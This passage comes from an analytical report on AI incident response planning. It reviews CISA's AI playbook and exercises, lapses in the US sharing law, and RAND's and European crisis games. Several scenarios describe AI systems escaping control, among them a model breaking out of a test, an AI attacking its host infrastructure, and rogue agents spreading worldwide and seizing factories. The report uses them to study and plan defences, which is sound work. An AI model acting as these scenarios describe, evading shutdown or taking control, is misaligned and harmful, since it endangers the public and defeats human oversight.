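Jen Easterly, then CISA's director, credited about 150 specialists in the two exercises with shaping the playbook. That figure is close to the sum of the two attendance counts, so it probably double-counts people who attended both. Several of the playbook's main elements existed before the Reston exercise.

| Element of the playbook | Can it be traced to the exercises? |
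|---|---|
| The decision to write it | No. CISA was already planning the playbook when it held the first exercise |
| The JCDC as the meeting point for companies and agencies | No. It has had this role since 2021 |
| Legal protection for sharing | No. It dates from 2015 |
| Attention to companies that use AI, as well as those that make it | Perhaps. Such companies tested the draft, but CISA had planned to include them before the first exercise was over |
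| Knowing whom to call | Yes, according to Romans, though the knowledge may be in people's address books and not in the document |
| Changes to the draft after September | Yes, according to CISA, which did not say what they were |

Showing that an exercise changed a plan would require the draft, the final text and an after-action report explaining the differences. CISA's web page for the series has the scenario from the first exercise, but not the second scenario, the draft or an after-action report from either exercise. Outsiders therefore cannot check whether the exercises led to good corrections, though they may well have, and other countries writing their own playbooks cannot learn from any mistakes in the American draft.

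Still, the playbook could have helped in the invented incident. On Friday evening the cloud provider could have notified CISA as well as its customer. When the distributor reported its break-in the next day, an analyst could have compared the two reports and seen that they described the same attack, perhaps before the power cuts. The developer could also have reported its stolen key.

But the provider would have had to want to do this, and its customer might not have appreciated a call to the government about an embarrassing security lapse. CISA would also have needed someone working on a Saturday. The playbook explains how to share information, but not knowing how may not be the main reason companies keep quiet.

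### Ninety kinds of sharing

Joseph Lucas, an AI security specialist who took part in the JCDC's work, makes a version of this objection in *Thoughts*, a short set of notes on the tabletop exercise. He thinks CISA ran the exercise very well and should hold more, but he complains that "information sharing" is too broad a problem because it covers many situations, types of information and relationships between sharer and recipient.

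A rough count supports him. The invented incident involves a developer, an evaluator, a cloud provider, a distributor, a cyber agency and a regulator. Each of the six could tell something to any of the other five, which makes 30 routes. With only three kinds of information (technical traces of the attack, the customer's identity and what the model can do), there are 90 combinations, and the obstacles differ among them. The provider can send traces to the agency fairly easily, but it will want a legal order before it names its customer. The developer may be happy to tell the agency what its model can do but strongly opposed to telling the regulator.

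Lucas adds that "public" and "private" are poor categories. A company may trust the Department of Defense but avoid the Department of Justice, because the latter prosecutes people. A group of companies that meets to share warnings may include a firm's suppliers, customers and closest competitors. He suspects that channels for sharing exist but that companies stay silent because the risks of talking seem larger than the benefits. He proposes asking each participant what it lacks, then working out narrower rules for sharing, including which details to remove before sharing.

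The playbook addresses part of this criticism. It covers incidents and vulnerabilities, which are narrower subjects than "information", and a company can find out what CISA may do with a report before sending one. This is an improvement, because uncertainty about what the recipient will do is one of the risks that discourage companies from sharing information. Using CISA as a hub also simplifies communication. If the other five organisations all go through the agency, there are ten routes to maintain instead of 30.

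However, with a hub, a message from the provider to the distributor has to go through two hand-offs. If each independently works 90% of the time, only 81% of messages arrive. If the hub is closed or short of staff, all the routes fail together. The playbook also leaves incentives roughly unchanged, so a company that expected to lose customers by reporting an incident in 2024 could expect the same in 2025.

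Lucas also doubts that an AI incident really differs from an ordinary cyber incident. He regards AI as a technique that banks, hospitals and security teams will use, and expects their existing procedures to adapt. Other participants told Axios that an attack on an AI-enabled system needs a different playbook from the typical hack. The stolen access key mostly supports Lucas's view, since intruders using other people's passwords are an old problem. His argument is weaker for a model that breaks out of a test by itself, because there is no intruder to lock out and the company best placed to explain what happened may also be at fault.

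He also thinks that security discussions focus too much on prevention, and that defenders gain most by detecting an attack sooner. Tabletop exercises don't help much with early detection, because the organisers normally start by telling the players that something is wrong.

### A smaller hub

CISA called the playbook a "living document" and promised to update it regularly. There is no public sign of a revised edition, a third exercise in the series or a company using the playbook in a real incident. A company could have used it confidentially, since the sharing law offers confidentiality.

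In July 2025, a CISA contract with the technology firm ICF expired because the Department of Homeland Security had not renewed it in time. A person familiar with the matter told Cybersecurity Dive that the JCDC went from more than 100 ICF contractors to 10. The JCDC's federal staff was small, and the contractors did much of the daily work, such as writing memos, arranging meetings and managing relations with more than 100 other agencies. CISA said it was taking steps to avoid any effect on its mission but would not specify them.

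It isn't known how many of the contractors who left had worked on the AI exercises. If those who left included the people who kept the contact lists, the JCDC may have to work out again whom to contact.

CISA as a whole lost more than a third of its workforce within a year of the start of the second Trump administration, according to Axios' *How Trump 2.0 has shaped and shrunk the top U.S. cyber agency* (2026). One employee told Cybersecurity Dive (2026) that the cuts had significantly reduced the agency's capacity to deliver technical services. Those who left included staff who kept in touch with infrastructure companies in the regions and would be the natural people to call an electricity distributor on a Saturday.

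The government has also been setting up other ways to coordinate. In July 2026 CISA announced ANCHOR-CI, a framework meant to expand information sharing with infrastructure companies (Edwards, 2026, *CISA Forms ANCHOR-CI Framework to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). In the same month the White House launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities that AI models find. AI developers and providers of essential services will use it to share findings and avoid duplicating work (Reuters, *US to launch AI and cybersecurity coordination group, White House says*). According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War manage the clearinghouse. They check incoming reports, remove duplicates and help get fixes to the companies that need them.

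Gold Eagle is closer to what Lucas wanted than the playbook is, because it handles one type of information for one purpose. A White House official quoted in *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (Gold, 2026) described the aim as keeping people from wasting effort on the same flaws. Companies can therefore see what they would gain by taking part. But the clearinghouse deals with software flaws, so reports of a stolen access key, or of a model that has left its test environment, would still need another route.

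In October, President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the federal government's dealings with AI firms, infrastructure organisations and civil society groups. CISA had no visible part in it, according to *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026). A company with an AI incident might now be unsure whether to call the JCDC, the task force, Gold Eagle or the FBI. The 2024 exercises helped companies work out whom to call, but the answer may have changed. A short exercise could test whether the companies and the agencies would now give the same answer.

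### A law that keeps expiring

The law that protects sharing has been just as unstable. Congress set it to expire after ten years, and it lapsed when the federal government shut down on 1 October 2025. Congress revived it until the end of January 2026, when it lapsed again for a few days. On 3 February the president signed an extension to 30 September that retroactively covered the period since the original expiry date. A stopgap funding bill then extended the law to 11 December 2026.

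A longer renewal has wide support but has stalled in the Senate. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) reports that Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that it include a free speech provision. The House has put an extension to 2035 into its version of the annual defence bill, and 35 business associations have asked Congress to keep it there. But some key lawmakers fear that the defence bill could fail for the first time in decades, because of disputes over the war with Iran and over its cost, according to Jewish Insider's *So much to do, so little time* (2026). As of 5 December, Congress had settled neither the defence bill nor government funding after 11 December.

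It is unclear how much harm a lapse does. In a letter quoted in Federal News Network's *CR extends cyber info sharing law through December* (2026), the industry associations describe Gold Eagle as "fundamentally at risk" without the law. Brown credits the law with a stronger response to Salt Typhoon, a group of Chinese state hackers who broke into American telephone networks. But Computer Weekly's *US punts renewal of threat data sharing law to September* (2026) reports that the autumn 2025 lapse appears to have had a limited effect on sharing.

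These accounts are compatible. A security team that has exchanged warnings with the same people for ten years will probably not stop during a lapse of a few weeks, especially if everyone expects Congress to restore the legal protection. But if an AI company has never reported anything to the government, its lawyers are considering the question for the first time, and they have good reason to wait when the protection may be about to expire. The lapses may therefore do the most damage to the new relationships that the JCDC exercises were supposed to build.

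A tabletop exercise is unlikely to reveal this problem unless the organisers plant it, because participants usually assume that the law on the day of the exercise will still be in force on the day of the incident. An organiser could add an inject in which the general counsel reports that the sharing law expired at midnight, and ask each company whether it would still make the call.

### Planning for Congress

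AI companies also hold their own exercises. Tom's Hardware's *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* summarises an October 2026 Axios story, which reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were privately working through scenarios in which a rogue AI disrupts banks, communications, power or water. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed that the company holds "preparedness exercises" in which teams discuss a range of possible scenarios, and added that the company does not treat these scenarios as inevitable.

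This sounds like a tabletop exercise for the company's own staff. Such an exercise can be useful for showing whether the security team knows who is allowed to shut down a model that earns a lot of money, and whether that person can be reached. But it would be a weak test of coordination unless outsiders took part, and the spokesperson did not mention any.

According to Tom's Hardware, the scenarios focus partly on how to educate Congress after a major incident. The planners expect that Congress might try to slow or stop AI development, and they think such an attempt would face significant challenges. Companies can legitimately plan for this, and airlines presumably also consider what they would tell legislators after a crash. But this planning doesn't rehearse the response to the incident itself. A company could be well prepared for a congressional hearing while its cloud provider's warnings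 still go to the billing department.

The two kinds of planning can even conflict. A company that expects an incident to halt its research has a reason to be very sure of the facts before it tells anyone, which can take hours that the distributor could have used to protect itself. An exercise could look for this by recording how long it takes to make the first outside call when engineers work alone and when government relations staff join them.

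### An exercise in search of products

The US Army hosted 14 senior cybersecurity executives at the Pentagon on 27 April 2026 for a half-day tabletop exercise called AI TTX 2.0 (Jamison 2026, *Army Hosts AI Cyber Exercise With Industry Leaders*). The participating companies included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks. In the scenario, a future crisis in the Indo-Pacific, an adversary used AI to launch cyberattacks that changed faster than people could respond.

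The Army asked the executives to come up with AI tools that could defend its networks, many of which are old and differ from one another. It plans to use its rapid prototyping and purchasing powers to test the results within 30 to 90 days. An earlier exercise in 2025 led to Project ARIA, an effort to deploy AI tools and the equipment they need.

The Army did better than CISA in one respect, because its exercise had a next step with a deadline. In three months it should be clear whether anyone has built anything. However, the executives work for companies that could sell the Army the tools, so they would probably not conclude that it needs a better contact list instead. Jamison's account does not mention any test of who would warn whom during the attack. The account answers the fourth of the five questions, about skills and tools, but contains little about the other four.

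Readers can quickly tell these events apart by asking what would count as failure, though newspapers may describe all of them as AI companies running crisis scenarios with the government or on their own. For the Army, failure would mean not getting a useful prototype. For the political planners, it might mean a ban on training new models. Only a rehearsal of the response would fail because the electricity distributor didn't hear about the attack in time.

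### Stolen models and other missing scenarios

Gekker and colleagues asked more than 20 leaders from industry, government and civil society what AI security work is most important and what gives the best value for money. Sharing information about incidents ranked second for importance and sixth for value. Developing response frameworks and playbooks ranked third for value but outside the top ten for importance. They apparently regard playbooks as cheap and worth having, but expect only modest benefits from them. CISA had already published its playbook when they answered, which suggests they thought more work was needed.

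The researchers' ties to Irregular are a good reason for caution about the ranking of standards for top-level red-teaming, which came second for value. Those ties matter less for incident sharing and playbooks, which the disclosure statement does not single out. Independent reviewers also read that statement before they assessed the paper. The larger limitation is that about 20 people, however well informed, are a small group to base a ranking on.

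A national strategy for deterring other states from stealing or sabotaging AI systems ranked first in importance. CISA's announcements of its two exercises describe incidents in AI-enabled systems that are in use, but do not mention the theft of a model. The second exercise concerned the financial sector. A developer may have rehearsed a theft privately or with intelligence agencies, but cloud providers and regulators would not learn what to do from that.

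An exercise about a stolen model would test different hand-offs from one about an attack on a bank. Customers complain when a bank's AI system goes wrong, but a model keeps working after someone copies it, so the developer may be the only organisation with any evidence of the theft. Suppose its security team notices that a large encrypted file has left the building, and thinks there is a 30% chance that the file contained the model. Calling the government now would probably raise a false alarm about the company's most valuable property, but the thief may make more copies if the company waits until it is certain. The threshold in the invented incident required a report only if someone had copied the model, so it doesn't specify what to do when the chance is 30%.

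A government can hardly deter theft by threatening punishment if it learns of a theft six weeks later or can't be reasonably sure who the thief was. Evidence of the thief's identity may be split between the developer's logs, the cloud provider's traffic records and classified intelligence that neither company is allowed to see. An exercise could give each participant part of the evidence and measure how long the group takes to put it together. This would need only a few more documents than an ordinary tabletop exercise, though some participants would need security clearances.

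The agenda also includes a case in which an AI system attacks the infrastructure it runs on. The experts ranked research into this threat fifth for value. The cloud provider would be the victim and the developer its customer, and each might believe that the other should shut the model down. The provider can switch off the machines, but doing so may destroy evidence of what the model was doing. The developer might want to keep the model running to study it. A contract could settle in advance whose decision prevails, and an afternoon's tabletop exercise with both companies would be enough to test whether it does.

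## Crisis games with government officials

In an AI emergency, ministers and presidential advisers would have to make some decisions that no contract between a developer and a cloud provider can settle, such as whether to blame a foreign state for an attack or order thousands of companies to switch off their machines. RAND, a nonprofit American research organisation that works on security and public policy, has built a two-hour crisis game about these decisions. Its researchers have run hundreds of AI crisis simulations, according to RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games*. The simulations use a method that was first applied to nuclear weapons more than thirty years ago.

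### From nuclear weapons to computer networks

In the early 1990s, the US Air Force wanted to know how the United States should respond as more countries acquired nuclear weapons. Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993), in *"The Day After..." Study*, put this question to 239 people from Washington's defence policy community, including officials, military officers, congressional staff, consultants and journalists. They worked in teams of 6 to 12, acting as advisers preparing for a meeting with the president. The four scenarios dealt with the collapsing Soviet Union, the Middle East, Korea and South Asia.

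Each exercise had three steps, and each step ended with a memo to the president. The first was "the Day Of", when the nuclear situation changed, for example because a country began to threaten others with its new weapons. In the second, "the Day After", somebody had used a nuclear weapon. The exercise then jumped back months or years to "the Day Before", and the team asked which policies might have prevented the crisis or limited the damage. People who have just advised on a simulated nuclear war will probably take that question more seriously than they would at an ordinary policy meeting.

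The researchers had considered other methods. A literature review would have covered only the few people who publish, and interviews would have taken too long. A survey would have produced percentages that looked more precise than they were, because the researchers could not draw a random sample. They also rejected a game in which a second team played the new nuclear power. Each game might have taken a different course, making the results hard to compare, and the researchers would have been too busy running the games to watch the players. Instead, everyone assigned to a scenario worked through the same crisis.

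This choice still shapes RAND's AI games. It makes the sessions easier to compare, but it also means nobody outside the president's circle can refuse a request, misunderstand it or fail to answer.

Millot and colleagues claimed to have found the main schools of thought that would dominate the debate in Washington, but did not claim that their findings had statistical relevance. Their claim is reasonable, because if 239 well-informed people talk through a problem, researchers will probably hear most of the serious positions, though they won't learn which is right.

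RAND soon applied the method to computer attacks. *Strategic Information Warfare* (Molander, Riddile and Wilson, 1996) describes an exercise that RAND ran six times between January and June 1995 with senior national security staff and representatives of telecommunications and information systems companies. In the scenario, a conflict between Iran and the United States over Saudi Arabia included attacks on computer networks. The participants found that a country might not know who was attacking it, which blurred the line between a crime, a police matter, and an act of war. There was no adequate warning system that could tell a strategic attack from espionage or an accident. The study's conclusions begin with the question of who should be in charge.

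### The AI version

RAND's current series deals with artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task at least as well as a person, though experts disagree about the definition. The researchers doubt that the US government will handle AGI mainly through laws and policies adopted in advance. They expect policy to develop through crises, so they want to learn beforehand what officials will need in one.

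*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of the method. Between 10 and 16 people play for two hours, without preparation. They usually play members of the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president on security. A facilitator plays the National Security Advisor and chairs the meeting. Players represent the interests of their assigned office but need not imitate the person who holds it. The scenario is set 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world that otherwise resembles the present.

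The game has two turns. In the first, an expert briefs the players on the crisis and answers their questions. The players discuss what it means, consider options their imaginary staff have prepared, and make a recommendation to the president. In the second turn, the expert brings news, usually bad, and the players repeat these steps. At the end, the facilitator asks them to look back at their first decisions. The old "Day Before" step remains only in sessions where the players discuss what could have prevented the crisis.

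Note-takers record the discussion, and RAND analysts later go through the notes from several runs. They want to answer three questions:

1. What were the players trying to understand, and what information did they look for?
2. What capabilities did they wish they had?
3. Which playbooks would somebody have to write and test beforehand?

This crisis game is closer to a tabletop exercise than to a game in which players face the consequences of their choices. RAND writes the second turn in advance, so even an excellent decision in the first turn will not prevent the bad news in the second.

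### Who attacked Los Angeles?

Smith and colleagues ran the Robot Insurgency scenario four times over two months, starting in spring 2025. It begins with a huge cyberattack on the United States. Somebody has interfered with self-driving vehicles, drones, robots and the control systems of water and power plants, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. An intelligence report describes similar attacks around the world. The players have to advise the president even though nobody knows who is responsible.

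The second turn takes place a week later. The intelligence agencies have confirmed that the attackers are AI agents that no human controls. The agents have spread through computer systems worldwide and begun to take over factories. Nobody knows their goals, and they don't communicate.

In all four runs, players spent part of the first turn on who might be responsible, and they recommended very different things depending on the answer:

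| Suspected attacker | What players wanted to do | China's role in the plan |
|---|---|---|
| China | Treat the attack as an act of war and pre-empt further Chinese moves, for example around Taiwan | Opponent |
| Terrorists | Build a broad international coalition | Desired member |
| A rogue AI agent | Lock down networks quickly to stop it from spreading | Necessary partner |

The United States cannot easily do all of this at once. If the president sends warships towards Taiwan and learns a week later that the attacker was a rogue AI agent, he must ask the government he has just threatened for urgent help. Players in every run thought cooperation with China would be vital in the second turn. They wanted a back channel, a discreet line of communication that both governments set up before a crisis.

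This makes attribution, finding out who carried out an attack, part of the coordination problem. The evidence would be scattered among the owners of the damaged systems, the AI companies and foreign governments, and one of those governments is a suspect. Players in every run proposed investing in faster analysis of AI-enabled attacks. They also wanted to know whether such an attack was deliberate or accidental, which may be harder to establish than whose model was involved.

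The players also looked for measures that would make sense whoever was responsible. They suggested strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and military communications, isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised, and planning how to neutralise dangerous robots, drones and vehicles. These are good candidates for an agreement before a crisis, because the parties can settle who does what without knowing who the attacker is. RAND calls them "no-regret" responses, but they still have drawbacks. The owner of an isolated data centre loses business, and a hospital may lose access to its patient records for a day. The players said they did not know what side effects their emergency measures would have and wanted estimates.

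### What the government would need from companies

Many players thought the government could not deal with such an attack with its current capabilities. Several of the things they wanted were privately controlled.

Players wanted to capture copies of the rogue model and study them quickly, but many noted that most of the experts who could do so were employed by AI companies. Some suggested that the government build its own team, and others preferred a partnership with the companies that it could activate at short notice. A government team would be more independent, which matters because the model's developer might be liable for the damage, but a partnership would be more likely to include someone who had worked on the model.

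Another problem was finding out what the agents were doing. The government has limited means of monitoring private networks, so it would depend on reports from the companies that own or run them. A water company could see a copy of the model at work without understanding it, and the AI company that could explain the model might not know where the copies are. A useful arrangement would have to connect these two companies, which may never have heard of each other before the attack.

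Players in every run also wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines without shutting down everything. To do this, the government would need to know which robots, vehicles and control systems are in use, who makes them and who operates them. Many of these machines come from abroad, so foreign companies would have to cooperate too. Some players suggested building physical off switches into the machines, since a compromised machine might not respond to a command sent over the network. Two groups discussed how to introduce such switches and raised concerns about civil rights and security. Attackers would also want control of a switch that lets the government stop every delivery robot in a city.

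The players did not know which infrastructure to disconnect first, so they fell back on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, which is too general for that decision. An official who knows that water is a critical sector still doesn't know which water companies use the vulnerable equipment, or whom to call there.

In the second turn, all four groups recommended measures that required large-scale coordination with companies, foreign partners and civil society. One group pointed out that the rogue agents had probably compromised much of the world's telecommunications, so the usual ways of reaching these people would be unreliable. The other three groups apparently didn't consider how they would deliver their instructions.

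Smith and colleagues mention no players from AI companies or network operators, and all the roles were in government. The games therefore show what people playing officials would ask of companies, but not how companies would respond. For example, they don't show whether a water company would hand over its records that evening or its lawyers would hold them back until the following week.

### A cabinet and its own AI company

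RAND's European branch took a version of the game to Germany, the Netherlands and France. It developed the exercises with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and Mila, a research institute in Quebec. In each country, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest et al., 2026) describes the results.

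In the first turn, criminals are using an AI model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks. The government has publicly supported and funded its developer. Ministers can pressure the company, but they would be admitting that they backed a dangerous product and damaging a strategic asset. In the second turn, a competitor releases an open-weight model that is just as capable and has few safety restrictions. Because anyone can download it, the ministers' influence over FlowGPT's developer no longer helps much.

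In all three sessions, the officials had trouble deciding when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis. Criminals attack companies every day, and the police and the cyber agency usually handle these attacks. Without an agreed escalation threshold, the officials spent time debating what they were facing and had less time to respond. Under a written threshold, the cabinet might meet once criminals using the same AI model have disrupted three hospitals within 24 hours. That number is only an example, and any number would be somewhat arbitrary, but ministers could debate it before a crisis.

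Even with a clear threshold of this kind, a government could miss the moment when the criminals cross it, because somebody has to notice that the same model was involved in all three cases. A hospital is unlikely to know. The developer might see it in its logs for FlowGPT, but there may be no central logs for the open-weight model, so investigators would have to compare evidence from the victims.

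The officials also had no reliable way to assess the model's risks themselves. They depended on what the developer chose to tell them, and the developer had an interest in playing the risks down. American players faced a similar problem in an earlier RAND game, described in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025). In that scenario, China starts a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months. An American company then announces that it has already passed a threshold it considers AGI, and asks for government support. Over six runs, players wanted a way to judge whether such technical claims were true, and a framework for dealings between the government and AI developers.

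FlowGPT's developer wants to look safe, while the American company has a reason to exaggerate what its model can do. Officials who had only learned to distrust developers would not know which way to adjust each company's claims. An independent evaluator would help in both cases, which is a good reason to have one before a crisis.

The European officials thought that public funding and procurement could give governments leverage to obtain more information. This seems right for a company like FlowGPT's developer, which could accept a duty to disclose incidents in return for public money. But the same money made the ministers reluctant to act against the company, so it would be better to write the duty into the contract in advance than to rely on them to be firm later. The approach would not work on a foreign developer that has never received public money. If the model is open-weight, though,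 the government's experts can download and test it without anybody's permission, an advantage that the scenario might obscure.

The officials discussed whether to share intelligence about the attacks only with a small group of trusted countries or more widely, even with potential adversaries. A small group can exchange sensitive details, but criminals can attack from, and through, countries outside it. The officials also considered international cooperation necessary but negotiations during the crisis too slow, so they wanted arrangements that governments could activate quickly.

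The officials all sat in the same cabinet, so they were not negotiating with real ministers from another country. Their judgement about slow negotiations probably reflects experience, and it deserves some weight because 15 to 20 senior officials took part. A joint session could test it better. For example, the German and Dutch groups could each receive half of the evidence about the criminals, and the organisers could time how long they take to exchange it.

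The players also concluded that specific, practical warnings to the most exposed organisations would be more useful than a general alarm or silence. Such warnings require knowing which organisations are most exposed, but the national agencies had no baseline assessment of how vulnerable critical infrastructure was to AI-enabled attacks. The Americans in Robot Insurgency lacked much the same information.

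### Pandemics, energy, unrest and a day in Ottawa

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises with 119 participants. In the scenario, a virus designed with AI is accidentally released and causes a pandemic, and several governments and groups race to acquire similar weapons. Players debated whether to restrict AI models or focus on people who might misuse them. These options require coordination with different organisations, because restricting models depends on developers, who would have to refuse certain requests or withdraw a model, while pursuing dangerous people is a job for the intelligence services and the police. Players gave the highest priority to better biological surveillance and early warning. The first sign of such a virus may appear in a hospital laboratory, whose staff would have no reason to suspect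 that an AI model was involved and probably no contact at an AI company.

RAND has also pooled 26 games from June 2025 to February 2026 in which social legitimacy, economic stability and technical control might collapse. Two of the five scenarios dealt with energy, one in Europe and one on the Korean Peninsula. The other three were called Cyber Surprise, Remote Control, and Business and Civil Society. RAND addresses the results to corporate leaders and civil society organisations as well as policymakers. Pooling helps in studying hand-offs, because a need that comes up in both a European energy crisis and a cyberattack is less likely to be specific to one scenario. But the party that must act differs from case to case. "Better communication with industry" could mean calling a grid operator in one scenario and an AI developer in another, so planners have to specify which in a playbook.

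RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games played between June 2025 and April 2026. In the scenario, China runs an influence campaign that exploits Americans' anger about AI, especially about lost jobs and safety, and then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to distinguish protest, foreign influence and sabotage in time. They also found gaps between the federal government and the states. For example, a local sheriff may be the first to reach a burning data centre, without a clear line to federal agencies or much understanding of what the building does. RAND recommends naming a lead agency for campaigns that cross jurisdictions and forming partnerships with AI developers before a crisis. The players, who took the roles of the president's advisers, included former federal officials, law students, academics and RAND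 researchers. A sheriff would have known more than they did about what information local responders lack.

About 30 security and intelligence officials, AI researchers and industry representatives met in Ottawa on 26 March 2025 for a full-day exercise. The hosts were the Privy Council Office, which supports Canada's prime minister and cabinet, and the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a think tank. *AI National Security Scenarios*, by Cass-Beggs and da Mota, explains that participants discussed possible states of the world in 2030, from stalled AI progress to a superintelligence that nobody controls. The event was closer to a workshop than a game, because participants did not have to manage an unfolding crisis. They could also put questions to people from the industry, which the players in Robot Insurgency could not. In the closing discussion, some proposed treating certain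 AI laboratories as critical infrastructure, so that the laboratories and the government could share information about security. Participants also wanted measurable triggers with a prepared response to each, and incident reporting with protection for whistleblowers and a "safe harbour" for those who report. Several said it was the first time people with such different backgrounds had discussed these matters together.

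### From a wish to a finding

Players in these games repeatedly asked for faster attribution, escalation thresholds, independent evaluators and better links with companies. The games provide some evidence that these measures would improve the response to a real crisis, but less than one might expect from the number of sessions.

The after-action reports mainly record what players said they wanted, and players could ask for something without giving anything up. Smith and colleagues list seven capabilities and five playbooks, and a government that funded all of them would have to cut spending elsewhere. The players might have made a more useful list if each had received 100 points to divide among the options. A player who gave 60 points to backup power systems and only 10 to attribution would then have to explain that choice.

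Scenario writers also choose which failures the players face. RAND withholds the attacker's identity in the first turn of Robot Insurgency, so it isn't surprising that players then ask for a better way to identify attackers. In the European game, officials who had no independent assessment of FlowGPT asked for independent assessments. These requests may still be right, since a writer may leave out an evaluator because the country really has none. But then the evidence for the gap is the writer's knowledge of the country, and playing the game doesn't add to it.

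The players' reasoning can still add something that the scenario did not contain. For example, RAND's players worked out for themselves that the best response to China and the best response to a rogue agent are incompatible. They also worked out the point about compromised telephones, and readers can check both arguments. Such arguments are the most valuable product of the games because they do not depend on how many players agreed.

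The games also had no comparison group. To show that an escalation threshold helps, RAND would have to give one to some groups, withhold it from others, and compare how quickly or how well they respond. It would also need a measure of a good response, which is hard to find when the second turn is the same whatever the players decide. The next table lists a few of the players' wishes, the part of the scenario that may have prompted each one, and a test that could give a surprising result. The tests are suggestions and not part of RAND's reports.

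| What players wanted | What the scenario had supplied | A test that could surprise |
|---|---|---|
| Faster attribution | An attack by an unknown party | Name the attacker at the start for half the groups, and see whether they agree on a plan sooner |
| Escalation thresholds | A growing wave of attacks that nobody has classified | Give half the groups a written threshold, and time how long they take to declare a crisis |
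| Independent evaluation of models | A developer whose word nobody can check | Ask the national evaluator to assess an unfamiliar model within 48 hours |
| Targeted shutdown of machines | Compromised robots and vehicles | Ask a manufacturer to switch off one test fleet on a Sunday |

The last two tests do not need a game at all, since they are drills in HSEEP's terms.

The results also depend on the analysts' judgement. RAND's note-takers record both explicit requests and capabilities that the discussion seems to imply, and analysts who watched the sessions then decide which issues mattered most. Smith and colleagues do not describe checking whether a second analyst would draw the same list from the same notes. The agreement between the reports is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the same organisation designed the games and several researchers worked on more than one of them. Players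 in both 1995 and 2025 complained that they could not tell who was attacking, but RAND had written an ambiguous attack into both games.

The players' backgrounds also matter. Robot Insurgency had 50 participants, of whom 17 were current or former government principals or staff, by Smith and colleagues' count. The other 33 were analysts from RAND and elsewhere, 15 of them junior. Analysts made up 11 of the 12 players in the third run, while all 11 players in the fourth were current or former government people. Some former officials had been deputy secretaries, so the group did include people who knew firsthand how such meetings go. But a statement about what "participants in all exercises" wanted covers both the third group and the fourth, and a junior analyst playing the Secretary of the Treasury may not know what the Treasury can already do.

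### Many short runs

RAND designed the games for discovery, which answers part of this criticism well. Rich Girven, who works on the series, describes the goal as "not prediction but preparedness". By his count, an earlier stage of the series had 52 runs of nine scenarios and took more than 1,400 hours of players' time. That is about 13 players per two-hour run.

The games are short and need no preparation, so RAND can repeat them with many different groups. Smith and colleagues argue that this breadth is particularly useful for AGI because nobody knows which experience will be relevant. A Treasury official, for example, may think of bank payments when everyone else is thinking about drones. The researchers deliberately mixed AI specialists with officials who knew little about the technology, and invited people from the defence, diplomatic, financial and intelligence parts of government.

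The observation about compromised telephones shows how much repetition can help. Suppose that a quarter of all groups would think of it, and that the groups do so independently. The chance that at least one of *n* groups raises the point is then

1 − 0.75ⁿ.

That gives 25% for a single run, 68% for four runs and 94% for ten. RAND could easily have missed the problem if it had played Robot Insurgency only once. The 25% figure is a guess based on one group in four, and groups full of people from the same institute are not really independent, which is a reason to vary the players as well as add runs. The calculation applies to finding ideas. Estimating how many officials hold a view, or testing whether a measure works, requires a different design and usually many more sessions.

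The four runs of Robot Insurgency took about 100 hours of players' time. RAND could have used almost the same amount to run a single eight-hour game with 12 players. A longer game leaves time for several teams to negotiate, withhold information and react to each other, so it could include both sides of a hand-off. But with one group, the result depends heavily on who attends, and few serving ministers or deputy secretaries will give up a whole day. RAND's choice of several shorter games seems right for a first exploration of the problem.

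Short games also make it easier to keep up with changes in AI. The spring 2025 players imagined an attack in late 2025 or early 2026 and assumed that computer systems would be about as vulnerable as they were when the game was played. RAND can change a two-hour scenario between runs, and it made small changes to Robot Insurgency to sharpen the discussion. Because the four runs were not quite identical, a difference between two of them might come from the players or from the new wording.

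RAND plans to run the scenario again with some of the changes that earlier players wanted. Future players might be able to identify the attacker quickly, or the scenario might assume better protected infrastructure. RAND may also give them finished playbooks to criticise. If players who know the attacker from the start still cannot agree on what to ask of the AI companies, slow attribution was not the main problem. RAND could make the playbook sessions more demanding by inviting someone from an AI company's security team and someone from a water company, who could say whether the playbook lists the right phone number and who answers it at night.

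## Role-playing games between rival developers and states

Everyone in RAND's Day After games advises the same president, so no player gains by breaking an agreement the group has just recommended. Games in which the players have opposing goals are a harder test of an agreement. If one team runs an American AI company and another runs the Chinese government, a rule about reporting dangerous incidents has to work on players who would rather report late or not at all, and who look for loopholes because finding them helps them win.

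Two games of this kind have each been run dozens of times. Researchers from Cambridge, Oxford and Wichita State University designed Intelligence Rising. The AI Futures Project, which also proposed scenario scrutiny, runs a tabletop exercise based on its *AI 2027* story. Both games are about a race to build very powerful AI, so they test deals between governments and developers. They show little about whether a cloud provider would reach the right contact outside working hours.

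### A turn of Intelligence Rising

The designers wanted decision-makers to stress-test their assumptions about AI, according to CSER's *Intelligence Rising*, the game's page at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2025), in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics*, describe how it works. Usually 8 to 12 people play, in four teams. Two teams are the governments of the United States and China, and the other two are technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents about two years and goes roughly as follows:

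1. The teams negotiate. Nobody has to mean what they promise.
2. Each team picks two policy actions, which can be anything the players think of, such as a treaty, a law or a cyberattack.
3. Each team divides its research capacity among projects on a "technology tree", a chart that shows which advances depend on which.
4. All teams commit to their choices before they know what the others have chosen. They can keep actions or research secret.
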